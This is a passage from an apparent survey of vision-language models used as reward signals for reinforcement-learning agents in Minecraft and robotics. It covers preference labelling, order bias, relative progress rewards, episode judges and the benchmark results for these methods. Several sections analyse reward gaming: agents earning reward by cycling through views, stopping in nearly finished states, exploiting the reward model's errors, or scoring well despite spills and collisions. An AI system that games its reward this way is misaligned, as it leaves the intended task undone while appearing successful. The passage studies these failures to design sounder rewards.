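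Wang and colleagues found that agents did worse on three of four tasks when the VLM had to choose between two images in a single stage. A prompt that suits one model and task may therefore work poorly for another. Testing several prompts on 100 labelled pairs takes only a few minutes with most of these models, so it is worth doing before each new task.

### Tests of newer models

Stronger models than those in Chen and colleagues' test are now available. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off, to train agents on three robot tasks. They compared RL-VLM-F's two-stage prompt with a one-stage prompt and with rankings of three to five images. To learn from a ranking, their reward model treats it as a series of choices (the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on) and applies a formula like Bradley–Terry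 to each. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds, with standard errors:

| Labels | VLM calls per round | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, two stages | 8 | 92 ± 5 | 39 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 |
| Pairs, one stage | 4 | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
| Rankings of three | 4 | 74 ± 11 | 40 ± 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Rankings of four | 4 | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
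| Rankings of five | 4 | 81 ± 10 | 54 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 |
| Oracle baseline, no VLM | 0 | 86 ± 10 | 100 ± 0 | 88 ± 8 |

The spreads are too large to tell whether any format is best. The two-stage prompt had no clear advantage with this newer model, although it needed twice as many calls. On the door and button tasks, the gap to the oracle is much larger than the differences between formats. Katkuri and colleagues also had to try various camera positions and tasks before finding ones that worked. The VLMs they tested struggled with scenes where the robot had to grasp something.

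Smaller models remain unreliable. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, took 100 images for each of seven robot tasks and had a VLM compare them in every combination and both orders, 10,000 comparisons per task. They used Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, for the first four tasks in the table and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, for the other three:

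| Task | Chose the second image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 81% | 59% |
| Open a window | 94% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 93% | 48% |
| Open a door | 89% | 49% |
| Open a microwave | 40% | 75% |
| Turn on a burner | 41% | 70% |
| Flip a light switch | 56% | 60% |

Since every pair appeared in both orders, an unbiased model would choose the second image about half the time. Ovis2 chose it in at least 81% of cases. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that this kind of bias does not disappear in larger models. In its tests on image pairs that people had judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy changed by 8.9 points when the images swapped places, even with written criteria to follow.

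### The cost of the queries

Chen and colleagues label 50 image pairs for every 1,000 training steps, or 50,000 queries over a million steps. Phi-3.5 takes 0.38 seconds per query on the graphics card they tested, so the labelling takes about 5 hours. Querying it at every step would take about 106 hours.

These times are for short answers. Step-by-step prompts take longer because they produce more text and require a second query. With a commercial model, the researcher pays for each query instead of waiting for a local graphics card.

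Fewer labels may be enough. Müller and Kudenko tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels per round and found that 5 was clearly too few, while the other three gave similar results. Katkuri and colleagues reached an 89% success rate with the drawer using 728 one-stage comparisons. But when they cut the labels to one ranking of three images per round, or 182 calls in total, the success rate ranged from 0% to 85% across seeds. These experiments all used robot tasks with a fixed camera. Minecraft's views vary much more, so a reward model there probably needs more labels.

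### Wrong labels and averaging

Gemini chose the right image in 76% of the pairs for the cow-hunting task. If that rate held throughout training, 12,000 of the 50,000 labels would be wrong. These errors don't necessarily ruin the reward, because the network learns from many similar pairs and in effect averages their labels.

Suppose the errors are random, and 76% of the labels on pairs of a certain kind favour the image with the closer cow. The loss is then lowest when the Bradley–Terry probability is also 0.76, so the image with the closer cow gets a reward 1.15 higher. Perfect labels would widen this gap but leave the order the same. Random errors also cancel out quickly. At this error rate, the majority of 11 independent labels on the same pair is right 97% of the time.

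Averaging also removes much of the harm from order bias, provided the system presents each pair in random order. Suppose a VLM is right 95% of the time when the better image comes second, but only 40% of the time when it comes first. It would still choose the better image in 67.5% of comparisons. If the VLM always chose the second image, the labels would cancel out and the reward model would learn nothing.

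Errors that depend on what the images show do not cancel out. Suppose the VLM is right 95% of the time on two-thirds of the pairs but 38% of the time on the rest, perhaps because it chooses a clear image of a grazing cow over a blurred image of a cow the agent has just hit. Its overall accuracy is again 76%, but the reward model learns the wrong order for a third of the pairs. More labels of the same kind only increase its confidence in that order, and an agent can learn to exploit the error.

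Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the mistakes of language models and VLMs resemble errors of this second kind. They tested a leading method for filtering out wrong labels, designed for random errors. In most settings where errors were tied to the content, agents trained without filtering did better. An overall accuracy figure is therefore not enough to judge a labeller, and it also helps to know which pairs it gets wrong, especially those close to success.

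If the task has a reliable success reward, potential-based shaping can limit the harm from wrong labels. Müller and Kudenko used the reward model's output as the potential, scaled to stay below the success reward, so wrong labels could slow learning but not change which policy was best. On all five tasks in their main comparison, agents learned faster with this shaping than with the success reward alone. Adding the reward model's output directly to the success reward, as in RL-VLM-F, interfered with learning on three of the five.

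They also replaced the VLM with a simulated labeller whose accuracy they could set. On the door-opening task, shaping sped up learning when at least 60% of the labels were right. When most labels were wrong, the agents tended to do worse at first than with the success reward alone, but they still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong.

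## Rewarding progress between two moments

The reward model in RL-VLM-F scores each image separately. Chen and colleagues call this an absolute reward because it depends only on the current observation. A relative reward depends on an earlier and a later observation, and is positive if the agent made progress between them. Subtracting one absolute reward from another also measures progress, but absolute rewards have two problems that relative rewards can avoid. The score for the same view drifts as the system retrains the reward model, and some tasks have no fixed order of states to score.

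### Scores that drift during training

Suppose an agent learning to milk a cow has so far seen only empty grass and a few distant cows. Images of distant cows win almost every comparison, so the reward model scores them near the top of its range, perhaps at 0.9. Later in training, the agent often gets close to a cow. Images of distant cows now lose about half of their comparisons, and their score falls to perhaps 0.1. Turning towards a distant cow is as useful as before but earns a much lower reward. The agent's earlier estimates of future reward, which PPO relies on, are also out of date.

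The reward model still ranks a distant cow above empty grass, so a relative reward for turning towards the cow is still positive. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on one expert demonstration, using the reward models from 512,000 and 942,000 steps into training. The absolute scores differed considerably between the two models, while the running total of the relative rewards was much more consistent. A single demonstration shows that drift can happen, but not how often it is bad enough to disrupt learning.

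### Tasks that go round in a circle

The second fault is more basic. Imagine four places on a ring, A, B, C and D, and an agent that has to keep walking clockwise: A to B, B to C, C to D, D to A, and so on. If an absolute reward r is to rise at every correct step, it must satisfy

r(B) > r(A), r(C) > r(B), r(D) > r(C) and r(A) > r(D)

The first three conditions together give r(D) > r(A), which contradicts the fourth. No set of scores can therefore rise at every step.

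Training a reward model on these comparisons does not produce a useful compromise either. If the four comparisons are equally common, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all four places have the same score, which gives the agent no reason to move. Unequal scores would not help, because clockwise and anticlockwise laps visit the same four places and so earn the same total. Standing still in the best-scoring place earns at least as much as either lap.

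A relative reward can pay 1 for each clockwise step and −1 for each anticlockwise step. A clockwise lap then earns 4, an anticlockwise lap −4, and standing still 0. Potential-based shaping cannot do this. Without discounting, its bonuses for a lap are

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(D) − Φ(C)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(D)) = 0

whatever the potentials are.

Chen and colleagues built a small environment called RingWorld to test this. Agents trained with the relative reward learned to move clockwise around the loop, while those trained with the absolute reward did not. The running humanoid robot poses a similar problem because its legs return to the same poses with every stride. Adding a lap counter to the observation would restore a fixed order, but an image of the scene rarely includes one.

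### Getting paid for going in circles

A reward that can encourage an agent to run laps can also encourage it to repeat a cycle that doesn't help with the task. Suppose the comparator, the model that compares the two observations, is given three views of a cow. It ranks the second above the first because the cow is larger, the third above the second because the cow is nearer the centre, and the first above the third because the bucket is easier to see. An agent that cycles through the three views receives a reward of 3 per cycle without milking the cow. With an absolute reward, cycling can't yield more than staying at the best view.

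Even when the comparator is always correct, an agent can gain reward by moving in a loop if every improvement earns the same amount regardless of its size. Three short steps towards the cow followed by one long jump back earn 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, although the agent ends up where it began. In Minecraft, an agent might do something similar by turning the camera towards the cow in small movements and away in one large one.

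Rewarding the difference between two absolute scores would close this loophole, because the large loss would cancel the three small gains. But it also could not reward laps on the ring. The designer has to decide whether the task needs a reward for cycles and, if it doesn't, how far to trust the comparator.

### How VLM-AR3L compares two frames

Chen and colleagues' system, VLM-AR3L, uses both absolute and relative rewards. A VLM compares pairs of stored images, as in RL-VLM-F, and the same labels train a reward model of each kind, so using both requires no extra VLM queries.

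The relative model is a Siamese network, which processes both images with the same encoder. The encoder, a small image network, turns each image into 128 numbers. A second network takes all 256 numbers and outputs the probability that the first image is closer to the goal. Chen and colleagues train three such models from different random starting points and average their outputs.

While the agent learns, the system compares the current frame with the frame from 16 steps earlier, because neighbouring frames are often too similar to judge. It does this twice:

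- p⁺ is the probability that the current frame is better, with the current frame first.
- p⁻ is the probability that the earlier frame is better, with the earlier frame first.

The agent earns +1 if p⁺ is above a threshold τ and p⁻ is below 1 − τ. It earns −1 if p⁻ is above τ and p⁺ is below 1 − τ, and 0 in all other cases. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.52, so the lower limit is 0.48:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Reward |
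|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | +1 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.53 | 0.47 | +1 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | −1 |

Because the threshold is so low, the reward depends much more on whether the network's answers are consistent than on how confident they are, as the third and fourth rows show. In the third row, the network's confidence is barely above chance, but its answers agree, so the agent gets the full reward. In the fourth row, the network is very confident both times, but it picks whichever image comes first, so the agent gets nothing.

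The check also handles ties. Chen and colleagues' training procedure relabels a tie as a win for the first image, so the network learns to favour whichever of two equally good frames comes first. Swapping the frames then produces conflicting answers, and the reward is correctly 0.

Because each frame is compared with the one 16 steps earlier, a single improvement can be rewarded more than once. If a cow comes into view and stays there, each of the next 16 comparisons is with a frame that had no cow, so the agent can receive a total reward of up to 16. After that, both frames contain the cow, and the relative reward drops back to 0 even if the agent keeps watching it.

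The final reward is an equal mix of the two models, each scaled to the same range:

R = 0.5 × absolute reward + 0.5 × relative reward

Suppose the absolute score of a close view of the cow is 0.4. The agent receives 0.7 per step while the relative model detects progress and 0.2 per step once the agent stands still. Because of the absolute half of the reward, the agent can still receive more reward for watching the cow than for milking it.

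The 16-step gap is also short compared with the time it takes to build something. In Minecraft, it may last less than a second, enough to place a few blocks at most. While an agent collects wood for a shelter, the comparison would be between two views of a tree, and neither would look more like a shelter than the other.

### Success rates in Minecraft

VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached 100% success on the six control and robot tasks, so their success rates differ only on the Minecraft tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors over three seeds. Chen and colleagues also trained VLM-AR3L with labels from two smaller models.

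| Method and labelling VLM | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow | Combat a spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-AR3L, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 ± 0 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 2 | 85 ± 5 |
| RL-VLM-F, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 ± 32 | 47 ± 38 | 29 ± 22 | 53 ± 36 |
| VLM-AR3L, Phi-3.5 Vision | 81 ± 18 | 53 ± 34 | 37 ± 29 | 83 ± 13 |
| VLM-AR3L, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 43 ± 9 | 33 ± 19 | 19 ± 9 | 52 ± 23 |

With Gemini's labels, VLM-AR3L did better than RL-VLM-F on all four tasks, though RL-VLM-F's results varied too much between runs for any single task to be conclusive. VLM-AR3L's results varied much less. At milking, VLM-AR3L also far exceeded the 38% that agents achieved with the hand-written dense reward.

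Picking each run's best checkpoint makes these results look better than a typical checkpoint would. The 95% is also odd. Five test episodes can only give rates in steps of 20 percentage points, so three runs at 95% must involve more episodes or some kind of averaging.

The choice of labeller mattered about as much as the choice of reward. VLM-AR3L with MiniCPM's labels did slightly worse on every Minecraft task than RL-VLM-F with Gemini's labels. A labeller's accuracy on test pairs did not always predict how well its labels would train agents. Phi-3.5 labelled the milking pairs more accurately than Gemini, but the agents trained on Gemini's labels milked more cows. On the task of pushing a ball into a goal, Phi-3.5 was right only 52% of the time, yet every run with its labels succeeded.

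### Removing parts of VLM-AR3L

Chen and colleagues tested three simpler ways of computing the relative reward, using Phi-3.5 as the labeller, and all three did worse than the Siamese network with the check in both orders.

One method uses the VLM's judgment of progress at every step directly as the reward, with no network in between. Each mistake then enters the reward without any averaging, and the method needs about 20 times as many queries.

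One way to reward progress is to subtract the absolute model's score at the earlier moment from its score at the later one. Chen and colleagues attribute its weaker results to noise, which probably also hurt MineCLIP's Delta formula.

Comparing the two frames in only one order caused notable drops in performance, possibly because of how ties are treated. If the variant uses only the order with the current frame first, it gives a reward of +1 for a tie, so the agent can earn reward by standing still.

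The team also trained agents on each reward alone. The absolute reward worked well on tasks with a clear overall measure of progress, and the relative reward was more reliable on long or visually ambiguous tasks. Combining the two was best or close to best on most tasks. Changing the 16-step gap had little effect, and so did changing the weights, unless the change nearly removed one of the rewards. These results are learning curves from few runs, so they support the general design more than any particular setting.

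### VLAC and the share of the task remaining

VLM-AR3L trains a new comparator for each task, while robotics researchers have tried to train one large comparator that works for many. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLAC, which takes two images and a task description and outputs a signed number for the progress between the images.

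VLAC learned from more than 3,000 hours of video of people using their hands and about 1,200 hours of robot recordings. The labels come from the clock. If a video of a successful attempt has T frames, the label for going from frame i to a frame Δt later is

c = Δt ÷ (T − i)

This is the share of the remaining time that has passed. In a video of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 gets a label of 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. The clock is a crude measure, so Zhai and colleagues made several corrections:

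- Each group of training pairs includes the same frames in reverse order, with negative labels.
- Two frames that differ by less than 1% in their pixels get a label of 0.
- In 5% of cases, the description belongs to a different task, and the label is again 0.

To estimate progress v over a whole episode, the system starts at 0 and adds up the comparisons:

new v = old v + c × (1 − old v)

Two judgements of 0.5 in a row bring progress to 0.5 and then 0.75. Each forward step covers part of the remaining distance, so correct forward judgements cannot take the total past 1.

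The team checked whether the estimates rose in the same order as a video's frames, both forwards and backwards. Given one example of the task, an 8-billion-parameter VLAC scored 0.89 on successful robot episodes, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.44 on failed ones. The model therefore responded differently to the failures, although its estimates still tended to rise during them.

Zhai and colleagues then used VLAC to train real robot arms on four tasks: sweeping a desktop, moving a bowl, unfolding a mat and scooping rice. VLAC provided the reward at each step and determined when the task was done. The policy had already learned from nearly 100 human-controlled attempts and succeeded about 30% of the time. After 200 episodes, it succeeded about 90% of the time. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from VLAC's reward, but not that this reward beats a simple reward for success, because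 all of the versions compared used VLAC's reward and differed only in how people helped the robot explore.

### Robo-Dopamine and the problem of accumulating errors

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a similar comparator on 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. Their labels depend less on elapsed time. People marked when each stage of a task ended, and the system gave every stage an equal share of the progress. If a robot takes 10 seconds to pick up a plug and 90 seconds to insert it, progress is 50% once it has picked up the plug, whereas labels based on time alone would put it at 10%.

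The label, which they call a hop, depends on the direction of the change. Suppose that progress goes from p to q, each between 0 and 1:

- If q is at least p, the hop is (q − p) ÷ (1 − p), the share of the remaining distance covered.
- If q is below p, the hop is (q − p) ÷ p, the share of earlier progress lost.

Going from 0.2 to 0.6 is a hop of 0.5, and going from 0.9 back to 0.2 is a hop of −0.78. VLAC's formula, taken literally, gives −7 for the second change because it divides by the small amount of time left. A running total of hops always stays between 0 and 1.

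A running total can stay in range and still be inaccurate. If a robot stands still while the comparator reports a hop of 0.01 at each step, the estimated progress after 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Robo-Dopamine therefore also compares the current frame with the start and with a picture of the finished task. It averages the two resulting estimates with the running total, so an error that builds up in the total has less influence. An optional check shrinks an update when the two extra estimates disagree, which may mean the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

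These comparisons require more information than VLM-AR3L uses. *Robometer* (2026) tested Robo-Dopamine as a baseline and notes that the method relies on richer task-specific context. For the goal "build a shelter", someone would have to supply a picture of the finished shelter, which brings back the problem that good shelters can look very different.

### Turning estimated progress into a safe reward

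Tan and colleagues do not reward the robot for each increase in progress because, they argue, this would encourage it to stop at a safe, nearly finished state. For example, suppose a robot at 0.9 progress tries to insert a plug. Half of its attempts succeed and raise progress by 0.1, while the other half knock the plug out and lower progress by 0.5. If the robot needs 30 steps to recover from a failure and the discount factor γ is 0.99, its expected discounted reward for trying until it succeeds is slightly below zero. Standing still gives a reward of exactly zero, so the robot does better by not trying.

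Robo-Dopamine instead uses estimated progress as the potential in potential-based shaping and adds a reward of 1 for finishing. The shaping bonuses then don't affect which policy is best, even if the progress estimates are wrong, and the reward for finishing makes the task worth attempting. But the system judges the task finished when estimated progress reaches 95%, so an overestimate can still earn the finishing reward for an incomplete task.

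The team removed parts of the system on three real tasks:

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
| Running total only | 70.0% |
| Comparison with the start only | 65.7% |
| Comparison with the finished task only | 62.5% |
| No adaptation to the new task | 63.2% |
| No potential-based shaping | 41.3% |

Combining the three estimates helped, as did adapting the comparator with one demonstration of the new task. Changing the shaping had the largest effect. Without shaping, the robot tended to stop in states that scored well but did not complete the task.

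Across eight real tasks, the full system reached an average success rate of 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for a sparse reward. The two systems also used different learning methods, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. On ten simulated tasks, the final rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but with the full system the robot needed 395 episodes instead of 560 to reach most of its final success rate. This is consistent with shaping that speeds up learning without changing the goal.

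### Failures that do not look like success in reverse

VLAC and Robo-Dopamine learn what lost progress looks like mainly from videos of successful attempts played in reverse. This works for some mistakes. In examples from *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Robo-Dopamine's score falls sharply when a robot drops a block. But reversed successes don't show other mistakes, such as a robot repeatedly missing a cup or pushing it out of reach.

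In *ProgressFlip*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected real failures by recording when a person took over from a struggling robot. They trained a model to score progress as negative before the takeover and positive again after it. They didn't specify how negative the score should be, because one robot may have been stuck while another was undoing its work. They then used the scores to choose which recorded actions a robot should imitate most. The robot succeeded at clearing a table 90.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for ordinary imitation, although part of the gain came from giving more weight to difficult stages.

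Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, tested how absolute and relative labels work together. Their absolute labels are the share of time elapsed in successful episodes. Their relative labels state only that one moment was better than another, for example that a robot had made more progress before it dropped the cup than afterwards. They trained a progress model on each kind of label and on both:

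| Labels | Relations predicted correctly | Average range of the progress scores |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute only | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Relative only | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Both | 54.5% | 0.510 |

The model trained only on relative labels was best at predicting which moment was better, but it gave different moments almost identical scores, so the shaping bonuses based on those scores were tiny. Adding absolute labels gave the scores a usable scale. On all four tasks tested, agents learned faster with the model trained on both kinds of label than with a model trained on either kind alone. VLM-AR3L avoids the scale problem by giving a fixed reward for each change it detects.

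### Tests by other teams

Both Zhai and colleagues and Tan and colleagues measured how well progress estimates match the order of frames in successful videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that any score that rises with time passes this test. They examined 27 evaluators on robot videos and found that scores given during an episode tracked how far along the episode was more closely than they tracked the actual state of the task.

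Training results are also mixed. Nie and colleagues used Robo-Dopamine to improve an existing robot policy on four groups of simulated tasks. Compared with a sparse reward, it raised the success rate from 47.4% to 57.6% on one group and from 26.8% to 31.7% on another, but did not help on the other two. Their own model did better on all four. It had 200 episodes per group to adapt to the tasks, while Robo-Dopamine had one demonstration per task, the recommended number.

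Learning from scratch is harder, because a new policy spends much of its time in situations that no demonstration contains. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both comparators, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine, on 12 simulated robot tasks without any other reward. Several of the VLM rewards they tested worked fairly well on simple tasks such as closing a door, but both comparators did worse overall than the team's own system. That system rewards the agent for following a generated video of the task and uses GPT-5.5 only to judge whether promising episodes succeeded.

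## Having a model judge whole episodes

Most of the VLM rewards described so far judge one image, a pair of images or, with MineCLIP, a clip of 16 frames. A generative VLM can also judge a whole attempt using frames from the entire episode. Suppose an agent ends an episode standing inside a small hut in Minecraft. The last frame shows only one wall, but earlier frames show the other walls and the roof. They also show whether the agent built the hut or walked into an existing one, and whether it tore down a villager's house to get the planks.

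The simplest model of this kind is a success detector, which judges whether an agent has completed a task. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) treats this as question answering, giving the VLM Flamingo an image or a short clip and asking whether the agent succeeded. A single image is enough for a task with a recognisable end state, such as a closed door, but a task like walking once around a tree requires several frames. The clips had 8 frames, taken one second apart. At that rate, the moment a Minecraft agent fills its bucket will usually fall between two frames, so the model has to infer the action from the full bucket in a later frame.

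### Working out which steps deserve credit

A verdict on an episode doesn't identify the steps that led to success. If the agent receives the verdict as a reward only at the end of a long episode, discounting leaves almost none of it at the first step, so the agent learns slowly about its early decisions.

Another option is to give every step in the episode the same reward. Useless steps in a successful episode then get as much reward as useful ones, but over many episodes the useful steps get a higher average reward. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of the episodes in which it turns towards the cow at the start and in 10% of the others. The average reward for turning towards the cow is then four times the average for not doing so, and a hundred episodes of each kind are enough to make the difference clear.

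Some systems also compare attempts that start from the same situation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, made eight attempts at a time and gave all the actions in attempt i the same credit:

credit = (Rᵢ − average R) ÷ standard deviation of R

Here Rᵢ is 1 if the VLM judged the attempt a success and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each action in those two gets a credit of 1.73 and each action in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. Yes/no verdicts therefore work best for an agent that already succeeds some of the time.

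### SIMA 2's task setter and reward model

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent that plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. It is a small Gemini model that learned mainly from recordings of people playing. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, also tested whether it could improve in an unfamiliar game without human demonstrations or a success check in code. The system has three parts, all based on Gemini:

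- The task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from there. It can also use the agent's past results to choose skills that need practice.
- The agent attempts the task.
- The reward model watches the video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.

The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

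The reward model follows a rubric that covers several aspects of performance, including whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. To write the rubric, the team collected a small set of videos in which people had chosen the better of two attempts, then adjusted the prompt until Gemini's scores agreed with those choices. Christiano and colleagues instead used human comparisons to train a network. A researcher could add a rule about side effects to the rubric, such as a ban on damaging existing buildings.

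Most of the experiments took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent first practised a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. At the start, it scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than the average for people with at least several hours' experience of the game.

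These scores came from the reward model used to train the agent, so they would also rise if the agent had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The comparison with people has another weakness because the rubric deducts points for unnecessary actions, and human players may have taken more of these without being less successful.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The task setter had instructions to concentrate on skills needed to advance in the game, and it spent extra time on the crafting menu, which the agent had trouble using. After training, a person told the agent what to do at each stage of ASKA's technology tree. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. ASKA defines what counts as a shelter, so this result doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment, and the agent didn't have to work out a definition itself.

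The third experiment used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from text or images. SIMA 2 practised mainly navigation tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Gemini again provided the scores, which rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where SIMA 2 had not practised.

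None of this self-improvement took place in Minecraft. The team used Minecraft only to test how well SIMA 2 could play a game it had not trained on. The test used 50 programmatic tasks from MineDojo and the simulator's own success checks. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, while its predecessor completed only two kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. SIMA 2 therefore has a reasonable starting point for learning from a Gemini reward in Minecraft, but the experiments do not show how well that reward would work there, especially on creative tasks.

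The SIMA Team also did not compare its reward model with another reward, so the ASKA results show that an agent can learn from episode scores, but not whether it would have learned faster from a progress estimate or a yes-or-no judgment.

### Progress values from shuffled frames

A judge that sees a whole episode can also score each frame, which helps with credit assignment. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced a method for this called Generative Value Learning (GVL), which requires no training. GVL prompts a VLM with the task and the frames of a video, and the VLM estimates how complete the task is in each frame.

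Showing a VLM the frames in order does not produce meaningful values, possibly because VLMs learn from videos in their normal order and come to rely on that order instead of examining each frame. GVL therefore shuffles every frame except the first, which serves as a known starting point for judging the others. The VLM generates the values one at a time, so each value can depend on the earlier ones. The prompt can also include other videos as examples.

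Suppose a robot opens a drawer halfway and then lets it slide shut. Given five frames in their normal order, a VLM biased toward increasing progress might answer 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If the frames are shuffled, it has to score each one from the drawer's position, and the scores might be 0, 25, 50, 25 and 0 once they are put back in order. But shuffling also hides the order of events from the model, which is a problem when that order is part of the goal, as in shearing a sheep and then killing it.

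Seeing all the frames does not ensure that the VLM will penalise side effects either. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested Robo-Dopamine, GVL with GPT-5, and ReWiND, a smaller network that learns from successful robot videos and altered copies of them. They summed each model's rewards over an episode and checked whether the totals ranked real robot attempts as human evaluators did. The three models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts correctly on picking up and placing objects, but 52% to 62% on tool use, where guessing gives 50%.

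In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the bowl with the lid, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. The models seem to have rewarded the movement of the lid and the nuts as progress, with little penalty for the collision or the spill.

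### RoboReward's grades from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained VLMs to give one grade to each robot episode. The model watches the video, but the rubric applies only to the final state:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but one major requirement or several requirements unmet |
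| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Under this rubric, a robot that breaks a cup on the way to closing a drawer can still earn a 5, unless the task mentions the cup.

Lee and colleagues chose grades after comparing three kinds of reward on three simulated tasks. They trained one VLM to judge whether an episode had succeeded, another to estimate progress on a continuous scale and a third to estimate it in five levels. They then used each model's output as the reward to improve a robot policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Both kinds of progress estimate worked nearly as well as the true reward, but the yes/no judgement was much worse.

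The true reward in this test was a yes or no, so a yes/no reward can work well when it is accurate, but the trained model had not learned to judge success accurately enough. A grade may also limit the harm from a mistake, because a judge that confuses "nearly done" with "done" is off by one level on a five-level scale but completely wrong on a yes/no scale.

Training a grader requires failed episodes, which most robot datasets lack. Lee and colleagues made some from successful videos. They kept the video and changed the task, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, which left the task partly done. Without these added failures, their smaller model's average error on the test set rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

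The test set has 2,831 episodes whose grades people checked. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.67 grades on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. The general models were all from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The general models' accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 0.40 grades on one group of episodes and 1.49 on another, so a researcher can't assume that a judge with a good overall score will be accurate for a particular camera and task.

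The team then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with episodes of up to 70 steps and a reward only at the end. The table shows success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With only 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% means little, but RoboReward's lead over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model, is large on both tasks. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work.

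### Robometer's comparisons between episodes

A failed attempt is hard to place on a progress scale. If a robot picks up a cup, drops it and knocks it out of reach, people may disagree about whether it ended at 20% or at zero, but they will agree that a successful attempt was better. *Robometer* uses both progress estimates and comparisons between attempts. Its 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict the progress at each frame, the probability at each frame that the task is complete, and which of two episodes does the task better.

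Its training data, RBM-1M, contains more than a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. For a successful episode with T frames, the progress label at frame t is t ÷ T. Failed episodes need no progress label. The training procedure instead builds comparisons in three ways:

- It pairs a better and a worse attempt at the same task.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and gives the instruction for one of them. The video of the other task loses the comparison, and its progress label is 0 throughout.
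- It plays part of a successful video backwards, with falling progress labels, and compares this version with the original.

Every video in a comparison has 8 frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to which attempt is better.

To test the effect of the comparisons, the team trained three versions and ran them on 976 episodes from scenes none of them had seen. Frame order is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. Episode order is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, so 0 is no better than chance.

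| Training | Frame order | Episode order |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failed episodes | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed episodes | 0.94 | 0.64 |

All three versions ordered frames equally well, but the comparisons raised the score for ranking episodes from 0.31 to 0.64. If there are no ties, this means the model went from ranking about 66% of pairs correctly to about 82%. Tests on successful videos alone would not have shown the improvement.

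On the same episodes, RoboReward 8B scored 0.47 for episode order, Robo-Dopamine 0.45, GVL with GPT-5 mini 0.19 and VLAC 0.08. Robo-Dopamine was run without the goal image it normally uses. Some of Robometer's lead comes from its larger dataset, but a version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data still scored 0.55.

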